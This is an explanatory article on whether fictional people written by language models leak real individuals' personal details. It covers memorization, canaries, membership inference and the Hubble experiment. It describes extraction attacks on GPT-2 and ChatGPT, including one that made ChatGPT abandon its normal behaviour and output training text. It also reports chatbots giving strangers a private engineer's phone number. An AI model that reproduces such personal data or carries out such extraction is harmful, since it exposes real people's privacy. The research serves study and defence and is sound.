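# Do Fictional People Written by AI Reproduce Real Individuals?

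## What is a synthetic person, and what would count as a leak?

A synthetic person is a profile, biography or record that a model has written and that its makers present as describing nobody real. Novelists use synthetic people as characters, software companies use them as test accounts, and social scientists use them as survey respondents. Hospitals and statistical offices release them in place of records they are not allowed to share. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it practical to produce synthetic people by the million. Those models learned to write from enormous amounts of text about real people, so the people they invent may carry details of real ones.

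Take Marian Holt, who is 52 and tunes pianos in Dayton, Ohio. Her phone number is 937-555-0142, and she has multiple sclerosis. Her name and number are personally identifiable information, or PII: details that can point to one person more or less by themselves, as an email or home address does. Her age, job and town are quasi-identifiers, which identify somebody only in combination. Many people in Dayton are 52, but a city of that size probably has only a handful of piano tuners. The illness identifies nobody. It is what a leak would reveal. (European law uses a broader category, personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.)

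Whether a profile like Marian Holt's can affect a real person's privacy depends largely on how it was written. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that synthetic data can still encode sensitive information about real people, in remarks that Penn Engineering reprinted from *MIT Technology Review*. Another common view is that such profiles can't affect anyone's privacy. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2025) describes synthetic data as mimicking the statistics of actual data "without containing any information from real-world sources".

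### Three ways to make one

The simplest way to make a synthetic person is prompt-only generation, in which someone tells a general-purpose model to invent a person and gives it no real person's record. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that monitor websites over long periods, fills its mock sites with 100 invented users. Each has a name, age, town, job and biography, and ChatGPT 5.4 wrote their messages and posts. Researchers usually call such profiles personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) lists uses for them in fields including economics, clinical psychology and web testing. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) points out that they also stand in for the human raters whose judgments developers use to train models. A real person's details in a persona could therefore end up in another model's training data.

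*Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest prompt-only collection with a documented method. It holds 1.4 million invented medical, legal, financial and other records, each with about 39 labelled attributes, and was built to train software that strips private details out of text. Without taking any real document as input, the pipeline draws a first name from a public list of US Social Security applicants, builds a basic profile around it, and has a model choose a type of document and a social setting. The model then drafts the record and revises it up to three times, while a score rewards variety across the collection.

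Some projects start from population statistics. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, sampled demographic outlines from a statistical model of census data and had a language model add life experiences and interests, partly to avoid the privacy risks of real records. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that the million synthetic people in Nemotron-Personas-USA, a widely used public dataset, are also based on Census Bureau statistics. Both projects count as prompt-only generation, because population statistics don't describe any individual. Prompt-only generation could expose only people whose details were in the model's training text, which for a general-purpose model could be anyone who appears on the web.

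In seeded generation, a real text or record goes into the prompt and the model writes a character from it. *Synthia* (2025) starts from the posts of real users of Bluesky, a social network. The pipeline removes handles, links, email addresses and phone numbers, and a model then writes a persona from what remains. The pipeline also keeps the graph of interactions between personas. The person at risk is the one whose text or record is in the prompt. Marian Holt, for example, could be based on a real piano tuner's posts and given a new name. This risk exists only if the seed comes from a real person. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) had five models write personas from 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in, so there was no real respondent to expose.

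In data-trained generation, developers train a model on one particular set of records, or train an existing model further on it (fine-tuning), and then sample new records from the result. A hospital might do this with its patient files. The US Census Bureau has investigated synthetic records of this general kind, and startups such as Mostly AI, Hazy and Gretel have raised money to sell them, as *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) recounts. The aim is to keep the statistics of the original records but break the link to individuals. If the link survives, it exposes the people in the dataset, who may be few and may all share something sensitive.

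These risks can add up, because a language model that receives a seed was also trained on web text. A persona written from one person's posts might therefore include someone else's phone number. The word "synthetic" also gives little information about how a persona was made. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers 8.3 billion persona records in a single format, some sampled from statistical distributions and others mapped from biographies, reviews, surveys and self-reports. A comparison of large public collections in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists FinePersonas, a set of 21 million personas, as derived from the web.

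### How a language model writes a person

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the developers have a set of parameters, not a table of people. Memorization here means that the parameters retain a specific piece of the training text well enough for the model to reproduce it, rather than just write something similar.

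To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. After "Marian" the model might give "Holt" a small probability and "Smith" a larger one. The probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The digits of a phone number come out by exactly the same procedure as the rest, so a memorized number and a made-up one look alike on the page. Left to themselves, models tend towards generic continuations and away from rare specifics, which is why Kim and colleagues supplied the first names from outside. (A chatbot with web search can also copy a detail off a page it has just fetched. That may harm someone too, but it is not memorization.)

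### Four degrees of resemblance

A synthetic person can resemble a real one more or less closely, and it helps to keep four degrees apart.

The weakest kind of match with a real person is a shared name. One of the invented users in *SentinelBench* is Chris Taylor, 29, a product associate in San Francisco. Many real people have that name, so the name alone would not identify any one of them.

The next case is a single real identifier, such as a working phone number. Marian Holt's number does not work, because American numbering rules reserve 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, but a model may well write one that does. In the clearest cases so far, people had asked chatbots for business contacts, not invented people. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave out the private number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer,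 as that of an online pharmacy, among other businesses. ChatGPT once gave it out as a restaurant's number. Between August and October 2026, Fernando received at least eight calls or messages from strangers. Gizmodo (2026) relays a similar story of a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

A profile that correctly links two facts about a real person is different. Suppose a real Marian Holt lives in Dayton, and the profile gives her name with her actual phone number or illness. Each fact might be harmless alone, or already public, but the profile links them, which a stranger could not have done.

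The highest degree of leak is a whole recognisable profile, which combines enough true details that an acquaintance would know who the person was, even without the name.

This order ranks the resemblances by how hard each is to attribute to chance, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does. It also leaves out much of what gets counted as leakage. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), a study of synthetic text made from private examples, counts a sample as leaked if a detector finds any PII in it, and by that measure 0.5% to 1.2% of its samples leak. The paper acknowledges that some of this PII may not come from the private data. A detector would also flag Marian Holt's phone number, which belongs to nobody.

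### Memorized or coincidental?

A synthetic person's resemblance to a real one is a leak, rather than an accident, if the real person's data in training caused it. The match is memorized if the output would have been much less likely without that data, and coincidental if it would have been about as likely anyway.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this kind of question into a measurement. For each of three text collections they trained 400 small models, every one on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document x had therefore gone into roughly 100 of the models and stayed out of the other 300. They then computed

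mem(x) = average accuracy on x of the models trained with x − average accuracy on x of the models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. An old notice in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65, so models that had trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A formulaic item about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that had never seen it had seen others nearly identical to it.

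That last result matters when the test is applied to people instead of documents. If a real Marian Holt's number appears on fifty web pages, removing any one page changes almost nothing, so every page would get a low score even though the models had plainly retained the number. To test for a person, the comparison has to remove all fifty pages. Running it on a commercial model would be far too expensive because it requires retraining the model hundreds of times, so most evidence about such models is indirect.

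Researchers commonly use two indirect tests for leaks. A canary is a made-up record that they plant in the training data to measure whether it leaks. If Marian Holt were a canary with a long random account number, and the model later produced that number, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Success can itself be a leak. If every record came from a multiple sclerosis clinic, showing that a certain piano tuner's record was among them would reveal her illness, even if no synthetic profile resembled her.

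Outside such experiments the answer often remains unknown, as it does for Fernando. A conventional web search for his number found nothing. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives competing explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on commercial pages in the models' training data. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have produced it without such a source, because the digits they generate are not perfectly random and some combinations recur. Google also pointed to a possible hallucination, meaning output with no basis in fact. Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. If the models memorized the number from pages about that company, his match would be coincidental under the test, because deleting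 everything about him from the data would not change the output.

Suchow and Gürkan (2023) argue in *Coincidental Generation* that people outside the training data have a privacy interest of their own when a model's output happens to resemble them. They define coincidental generation by four conditions: a model made the output afresh, people could confuse it with a real person or thing, that person or thing was absent from the training data, and nobody intended the likeness. They developed the definition mainly for synthetic portraits, and argue that every such portrait will look like some past, present or future person. Requiring absence from the training data suits a language model less well than a face generator trained on 70,000 photographs, because nearly anyone may appear somewhere in a language model's training text. A person can also be in the data without having caused the match,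 a case the counterfactual test covers.

Suppose a piano tuner named Marian Holt does live in Dayton, but the model would have written the same profile even if its training data had never mentioned her. Her customers may still read that she has multiple sclerosis and believe it. She would have to deny the rumour if it were false, and if it happened to be true, readers couldn't tell whether it was a coincidence or a disclosure. A working phone number can also involve other people. One woman who thought she was writing to a clinic sent Fernando her name, her photograph and an account of the menopause treatment she wanted. Deleting a person's data from the training set would not prevent coincidental matches like these.

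Conversely, a synthetic record can leak a real person's information without including their name. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients, and one synthetic record describes a Joan Pruitt, 52, a piano tuner in Dayton with multiple sclerosis. The name is false and the phone number is random, but the rest comes straight from a real patient's file. Anyone who knows the city's piano tuners could identify the patient and learn her diagnosis. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* describes how the internet company AOL published search logs in 2006 that it believed were anonymous, and within days journalists had linked many of them to real individuals. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) builds its personas from behavioural records that were already anonymous. The researchers released their code but withheld the personas that they could link to individual records, citing re-identification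 risk.

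## How does a language model come to memorize details about individuals?

A model usually memorizes a detail gradually, over repeated training on text that contains it. Take the line "Marian Holt, piano tuner, 937-555-0142", and suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token. A model that has never trained on this line can only guess the digits. It gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number a probability of about one in ten billion. (It might do better on the area code if the text mentions Dayton.)

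Training once on a line containing a ten-digit number might raise the model's probability of writing each correct digit from 10% to 12%. Because these probabilities multiply, the complete number becomes about six times as probable. If further copies raise the probability per digit to 50%, the model will write the whole number about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit, it will write it about a third of the time, and at 99%, about nine times in ten. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a model can train on many copies of a number with no visible effect and then start producing it reliably.

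By contrast, thousands of other pages contain "Dayton, Ohio", so the model already gives "Ohio" a high probability before it trains on Marian Holt's page. In standard training, the push toward each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If "Ohio" already has a probability of 98%, seeing it on her page changes the model very little. A digit with a probability of 10% gets a strong push, and since no other text helps predict it, the model can only learn it by encoding that particular sequence.

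*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) measures this distinction using sequences from a fully known grammar, so the researchers can calculate how well a perfect learner of the rules would predict them. That learner needs 14.51 fewer bits per sequence than a naive model. If a model improves by more than that on its training sequences but not on held-out ones, the extra improvement must come from remembering which combinations appeared. General rules account for nearly all of the improvement in predicting "Ohio", but they give almost no help with a random phone number beyond its format, so nearly all of any improvement there is memorization.

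Some memorization may be unavoidable. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses formal languages, finds that a model can't learn a language optimally without memorizing some of its training strings.

### Why one mention is usually not enough

Between two copies of Marian Holt's number, a model trains on an enormous amount of other text, including other people's numbers. This text adjusts the same parameters, and some of it undoes the effect of the first copy. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Pythia, a family of open models. They measured how much different training steps and parameters contributed to the change in a memorized sequence's predictability. For heavily duplicated sequences, much of the other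 training data pushed the parameters in conflicting directions and caused forgetting, which explains why the models needed so many copies. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, notes that when a model seems to have memorized something from a single exposure, it has often rebuilt a templated text or a frequent pattern. An email address made of someone's first name, last name and employer is a likely example, since a model could write it correctly without having trained on it.

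### Measuring what a model has retained

The usual test of memorization is to give a model the beginning of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and check whether it completes the passage exactly. The software takes the most probable token at every step, so each beginning yields one completion. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) applied a test of this kind to personal information in the Pythia models' training data. Longer beginnings produced more exact completions, but exact completions were common even with 10 tokens. The models reproduced usernames somewhat less often than other details, but the share of exact matches for usernames still reached 26%.

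Testing a model with a single attempt can miss much of what it has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token was the model's second choice at one point, so always taking the first choice made the rest of the output diverge from the passage. Randomly sampling each token from the 40 most probable gave a 16.2% chance of recovering the entire passage, so 17 attempts would give about a 95% chance of recovering it at least once.

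The general rule takes one line to derive. If a model writes the target with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This matters for synthetic people because their makers generate so many of them. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of writing a particular real person's number in any given profile. Someone who checked a thousand profiles would almost certainly not find it. In a collection of 1.4 million, the size of *Privasis*, the chance that the number appears at least once is 1 − 0.999999^1,400,000, or about 75%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed to reach any chosen probability. In this example, a 95% chance requires about 3 million profiles.

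The result is very sensitive to the assumed probability of one in a million. With p at one in 100 million, the chance of a reproduction in the same collection is only 1.4%. The formula also assumes that every profile has the same p, but a profile of someone called Marian is more likely to contain Marian Holt's number than a profile of someone called David. When the individual probabilities are small, the chance of a reproduction depends on their sum across the collection.

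Completion tests give the model the right beginning, but a model inventing a person has to generate that beginning itself. So p is the probability of generating the beginning multiplied by the probability of then completing it correctly. Suppose a model writes Marian Holt's number one time in ten when the text already contains her name and town, but invents a piano tuner with that name and town only once in 100,000 profiles. Then p is one in a million. A model can therefore have memorized a number very well and still hardly ever produce it in an invented profile.

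### How improbable does a match have to be?

Finding the number in a collection does not prove that the model memorized it. If a model chose all ten digits at random, any particular number would have a 0.014% chance of appearing somewhere in 1.4 million profiles. A p of one in a million would be strong evidence of memorization, because it is 10,000 times the chance rate of one in ten billion per profile. This comparison is usually impossible for ordinary prose because the chance rate is unknown.

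Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, estimate how much apparent memorization is ordinary predictability by also testing a model on similar text that it can't have memorized. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. Given 50 tokens of context, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

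A matching phone number is stronger evidence of memorization than an equally short match in prose, because ten random digits are harder to predict. A better test would compare how often the model produces real numbers from the training data with how often it produces equally plausible numbers absent from it, using identical prompts.

Cooper and colleagues also show that a model can memorize text it has no practical chance of producing. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a newer book by the same author as a baseline. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Some of those passages were so improbable that producing one would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word. The paper therefore proposes reserving the term "extractable memorization" for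 text that both beats the baseline and would appear within a realistic number of attempts. For synthetic people, the size of the collection naturally limits the number of attempts.

Exact matching misses memorized text that differs by a word or two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) presents a way to catch such cases with less computation than random sampling. Beam search keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of one. If the model has memorized a passage, many of those continuations should be close to it, and adding up the probabilities of the close ones gives a lower bound on the extraction risk. Near misses matter a great deal in a biography, where a reworded sentence can reveal the same illness, but not in a phone number, where one wrong digit reaches somebody else.

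### Copies, near-copies and model size

Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021. In 2022, they found that memorization grows log-linearly with the number of copies in the training data, so each tenfold increase in copies adds roughly the same amount, according to *Merlin* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that they also found memorization was likely to get worse as models grew.

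*Merlin* reports that later research by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact duplicates. They called the effect mosaic memory, because a model can piece a text together from partly overlapping versions. Repeated personal details probably appear more often in near-duplicates than in exact ones. For example, a piano tuner's number might appear on her own site, in a trade directory and in a church newsletter, each time with different words around it. Removing exact duplicates would leave all three in place.

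*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tests how well counts of duplicated text predict what a model will memorize. It treats two sequences as near-duplicates if their sets of five-token fragments overlap by at least 80%. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the sequences that a fine-tuned model would memorize. On datasets with a lot of duplication, the counts of exact and near-duplicates were strong predictors. For the Llama and Qwen models, combining these counts with features of the text predicted memorization better than measurements of the models' own errors and gradients did, both on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and on the emails of the energy company Enron. But frequency may not fully explain memorization. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), whose own experiments concern the cues in prompts,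 cites recent work in which the redundancy of the information explains memorization better than frequency alone.

### The Hubble experiment

The effect of repetition is hard to measure in ordinary web data, because a sentence that appears often may also be easy to memorize. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data and how often. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and the presence or absence of the inserted texts. The inserted texts included biographies, book passages, chats and test questions. Together they replaced only 0.08% of the smaller training set. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the repetition counts accurate.

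Most of what the experiment shows about personal details comes from biographies of fictional people, such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968. Each biography follows a template that gives a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and long random identifier, in that order. The team drew some of these details from statistics about real people, so that a person's name and university would suit their nationality. The team then inserted each biography into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, in effect using it as a canary, a text planted to test memorization. The team also inserted the opening sentences of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the people who brought the cases.

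After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model identified a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was considerably lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. In many of these tests, the model's answer was whichever of about ten candidates it assigned the highest probability. Getting the model to write the answer itself was harder.

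The team also ran membership inference attacks on the biographies. The simplest version uses the probability the model assigns to each text. The table gives the results for models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the attack perfectly separates the inserted biographies from those left out.

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
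|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, nothing inserted | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

One copy had hardly any detectable effect, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to show an effect. Text can affect a model's predictions without making the model more likely to reproduce it exactly. For inserted Wikipedia passages, four copies measurably changed the predictions of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but exact reproduction only started to increase at 16 copies.

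The models memorized biographies noticeably less when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how often a detail appears relative to everything else. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same density as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount of text that Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3. Large commercial models also have far more parameters, which increases memorization, so they may need fewer than 2,400 mentions of somebody, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

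Timing also mattered. The team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during one half or quarter of training. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had received them throughout. Checkpoints saved during training show that retention rose while copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one, and then declined. A person whose details appear near the end of training is therefore more exposed than someone mentioned equally often early on.

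### Which details stuck?

Email addresses were the easiest to recover. The models reproduced them with high accuracy under every type of prompt, even those with only the person's name and nationality. When asked to choose between the real address and very similar false ones, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens was right 86% of the time for heavily repeated biographies. For most other attributes, these sparser prompts worked less well the later the attribute appeared in the biography.

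Although the random identifier came last, the models recovered it easily when the prompt contained all the preceding text. When the prompt contained only the name, they never produced the identifier and continued with a generic statement instead. Given only a name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, but they identified the other attributes almost perfectly at high levels of repetition. So a model can memorize one fact from a document and not another, and testing it on phone numbers or emails reveals little about whether it memorized the rest of a person's profile.

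Nationality shows why the comparison models were necessary. Models that had never trained on the biographies often got a person's nationality right from the name, because they had learned which names are common in which countries. A correct answer was therefore no evidence that a model had retained anything about the individual.

The team also trained models on reworded biographies, which is closer to how real people appear on the web. When the prompt contained nearly the whole biography, the larger model trained on rewordings chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the one trained on identical copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on rewordings did better at high levels of repetition. Varied wording seems to make a model associate a fact with the person more than with a particular sentence. This kind of memory is more worrying for invented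 profiles, because the original sentence is unlikely to come up. The effect depended on model size, and the researchers couldn't get the smaller model trained on rewordings to write the details at all.

Traits that nobody had stated outright were much harder to recover. The team inserted chats by users with assigned personalities and asked the models to match each username to one of ten personality descriptions. The results were close to chance. When the models instead had to choose the username for a given description, the best result was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, against 10% for guessing. Wei and colleagues describe all these figures as lower bounds, since a better attack might recover more. However, the prompts named the person or quoted their biography, which a request to invent someone does not do.

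### Recall or a good guess?

Outside such experiments, a correct answer about a real person may be a good guess. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool called LMP2 that lets people check what a model links to their name. Of the 458 European Union residents in their studies, 155 only answered a survey and 303 tried the tool on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

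Each participant entered a full name, chose three of 50 traits, such as eye colour or employer, and gave the true answer for each. The tool then prompted GPT-4o with sentences that broke off in the middle of the last word, such as "Marian Holt lives in Da", and asked it to complete the word. It used five wordings, and for each one it tried the first two characters of the true answer and 20 random pairs of characters. To see what the name contributed, it compared the results with those it got when "this person" replaced the name. It took the answers that appeared most often and with the highest probability as the model's guesses.

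Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct, but the rate varied widely by trait. It was 94% for sex or gender, 84% for sexual orientation and 72% for eye colour. Only 2 of about 45 dates of birth and none of the 47 heights were right.

That pattern looks much more like guessing than recall. The traits GPT-4o got right most often have few possible values, one value that most people share, or a strong link to first names. Of the 30 people who tested occupation, 25 had seen or put that information online, but GPT-4o got only 2 right. For sexual orientation, fewer than half of the answers were online. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who thought it didn't. If GPT-4o were mostly recalling facts, it should have been more accurate for people with rare names, since fewer individuals share them, but it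 was slightly less accurate for them than for people with common names (46% against 50%).

Some evidence does point to recall. Participants reported 61% accuracy for details that they had seen or put online, and 32% for other details. The gap may reflect recall, although the details people post also differ in kind from those they don't. Staufer and Morehouse point out that accuracy stayed fairly high even for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, which guessing the most common answer would not explain. But the prompts contained the first two letters of the true answer. "Bl" suggests blue about as readily as "br" suggests brown, so the hint could account for part of this result. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of the hint's effect, but probably not all.

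The evidence of recall is much stronger for famous people. In a separate test on 100 public figures, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 selected were correct, whereas a random guess would be correct about once in 35,000 tries. Most of the eight models tested were clearly less confident about 100 made-up names, though confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Several models repeatedly gave "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a phone number, and "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness.

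The study provides little evidence about private individuals' most sensitive details, because so few participants chose to test them. GPT-4o got none of nine medical conditions and none of four phone numbers right. Four failures are weak reassurance, because even a model that could produce half of all participants' numbers would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

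## Do real personal details come out when no real person is named?

Most tests of memorization give the model a cue, such as a name or the opening of a web page, whereas someone who asks it to invent a piano tuner doesn't name a real one. The evidence closest to this situation comes from models writing without instructions, models listing phone numbers on request, and chatbots doing ordinary writing tasks. Chatbots have also given private people's phone numbers to users who wanted to reach a business.

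### Names and phone numbers from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages and searched them for copies of its training text, without trying to find any particular person. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, with 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version. For a third of the passages, the model started from only a marker that opens a text. For another third, the software made the first 20 tokens more random than usual to get more variety. The remaining passages began with 5 to 10 tokens taken from web pages.

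The team had too many passages to read, so they ranked all 600,000 with six automatic tests. One test compared how easily GPT-2 could predict a passage with how well a file-compression program could shrink it. If GPT-2 predicted a passage easily but it didn't compress well, it was probably copied from the training data. The researchers then searched online for exact matches to 1,800 high-ranking passages, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They found 604 different memorized examples.

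Most of these were news items, error logs, software licences and similar text. But 46 contained the names of individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details such as a phone number or an address, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. In the most obviously sensitive case, the team recovered one person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number, all accurate. The person had put these details online as the contact for a software project, but GPT-2 reproduced them with no connection to that project.

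These counts don't give a reliable rate. The researchers examined only 0.3% of the passages, so the full set may include many more than 16 private individuals. They also chose passages that looked memorized, so the proportion they found (604 out of 1,800) can't be applied to the rest. The passages generated without a prompt are the most relevant to invented people, and they yielded 191 of the 604 memorized examples. When the researchers ranked those passages by predictability alone, the personal details near the top were Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people, which had probably appeared many times in the training data.

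Some of the extracted texts came from a single web page, but GPT-2 could still have been exposed to them dozens of times. It went through its training data about 12 times, and a phone number or username can appear repeatedly on one page. These cases therefore may not conflict with the evidence that one mention is usually not enough.

Carlini and colleagues call their method an attack, but they point out that models also produce memorized text when nobody is trying to extract it. They found a memorized example among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could do. However, both models were built to continue web text, which includes many contact pages, so a model given no prompt may start writing one. A request for a fictional person should make that less likely, though a request for a realistic customer record might not.

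### Did chatbot training solve the problem?

A chatbot is a language model further trained to answer requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this further training had not removed the text ChatGPT, then running on a model called gpt-3.5-turbo, had memorized. An attack made it abandon its usual behaviour and produce text from its training data. For about $200 in usage fees, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different passages that matched the training data word for word. Hundreds were more than 1,000 characters long.

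Over 93% of the memorized passages came out only once, and about 4% came out twice. If ChatGPT had memorized only slightly more than 10,000 passages, the team would have collected the same ones repeatedly. The total was therefore probably much larger, and the team projected that an attacker with more money could extract far more.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues note in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) that both attacks are evidence that an adversary can extract individuals' contact details. They also report the developers' reply that such attacks break the terms of use and that models otherwise rarely reproduce their training data. The second point matters more for synthetic people, because someone who asks for a fictional piano tuner is not attacking the model.

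### Working out a detail from the prompt

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* argues that earlier research overestimated the risk, because many supposed leaks were details that a model could work out from the prompt. The researchers measure how much of a detail the prompt already contains:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share ÷ length of the detail

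They ignore punctuation and capital letters. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. For email addresses, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com", and then average the two, weighted by length.

Suppose the prompt is "name: Marian Holt, email:" and the correct answer is marian.holt@gmail.com. The prompt contains all ten letters of "marianholt", so the overlap for the part before the @ is 1. It contains four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" ends in "mail", so the overlap for the domain is 0.8. The weighted average is 0.93. A model could get this address right without having trained on it. Her phone number has no overlap with this prompt, but if the prompt included a fax number that differed only in the last digit, the overlap would be 0.9.

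The team tested three mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. The researchers took about 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number that appeared close together in mC4, across 32 languages. When they gave the largest model the 100 tokens before each detail, it correctly completed 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers.

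The results were even weaker when the prompt contained the name and at most one other detail. In almost 300,000 attempts, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, 143 of them at Gmail. It produced only 12 correct phone numbers, all for Russian entries, and in each case the person's email address contained the digits of the number.

A further check used 16,826 examples whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. The success rate rose with the overlap in almost exactly the same way as for the training examples. This matters for invented people because the model has already written the person's name when it writes the email address. If it gives an invented Marian Holt the address marian.holt@gmail.com, somebody may well own that address by coincidence.

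Some successes were harder to explain. The largest model completed one English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20 and one Swedish number with an overlap of 0.33. It was very unlikely to guess the remaining digits correctly, so it had probably memorized both numbers. These were exceptions among tens of thousands of attempts, so removing cues made memorization rare but did not eliminate it.

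### Asking for phone numbers without naming anyone

In the part of the study most relevant to synthetic people, the researchers used prompts that named no one. They asked the models, in each of the 32 languages, to list some phone numbers or personal email addresses. They collected 20,000 answers of 256 tokens for each language and type of detail, or about 328 million tokens in total. The table gives the number of real details each model produced, with the researchers' true-positive rate in brackets.

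| Model | Real email addresses | Real phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 140 (0.29%) | 2,074 (0.28%) |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 217 (0.34%) | 2,015 (0.23%) |
| 560 million parameters | 19 (0.62%) | 16 (0.77%) |

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* describes this leakage as negligible. The rates are certainly low, but 2,074 real phone numbers is a lot of phone numbers. If a collection of 1.4 million synthetic people gave each person one number, and 0.28% of those numbers were real, about 3,900 real numbers would end up in it. (This is only a rough illustration, since a request for a list is not a request for a person.)

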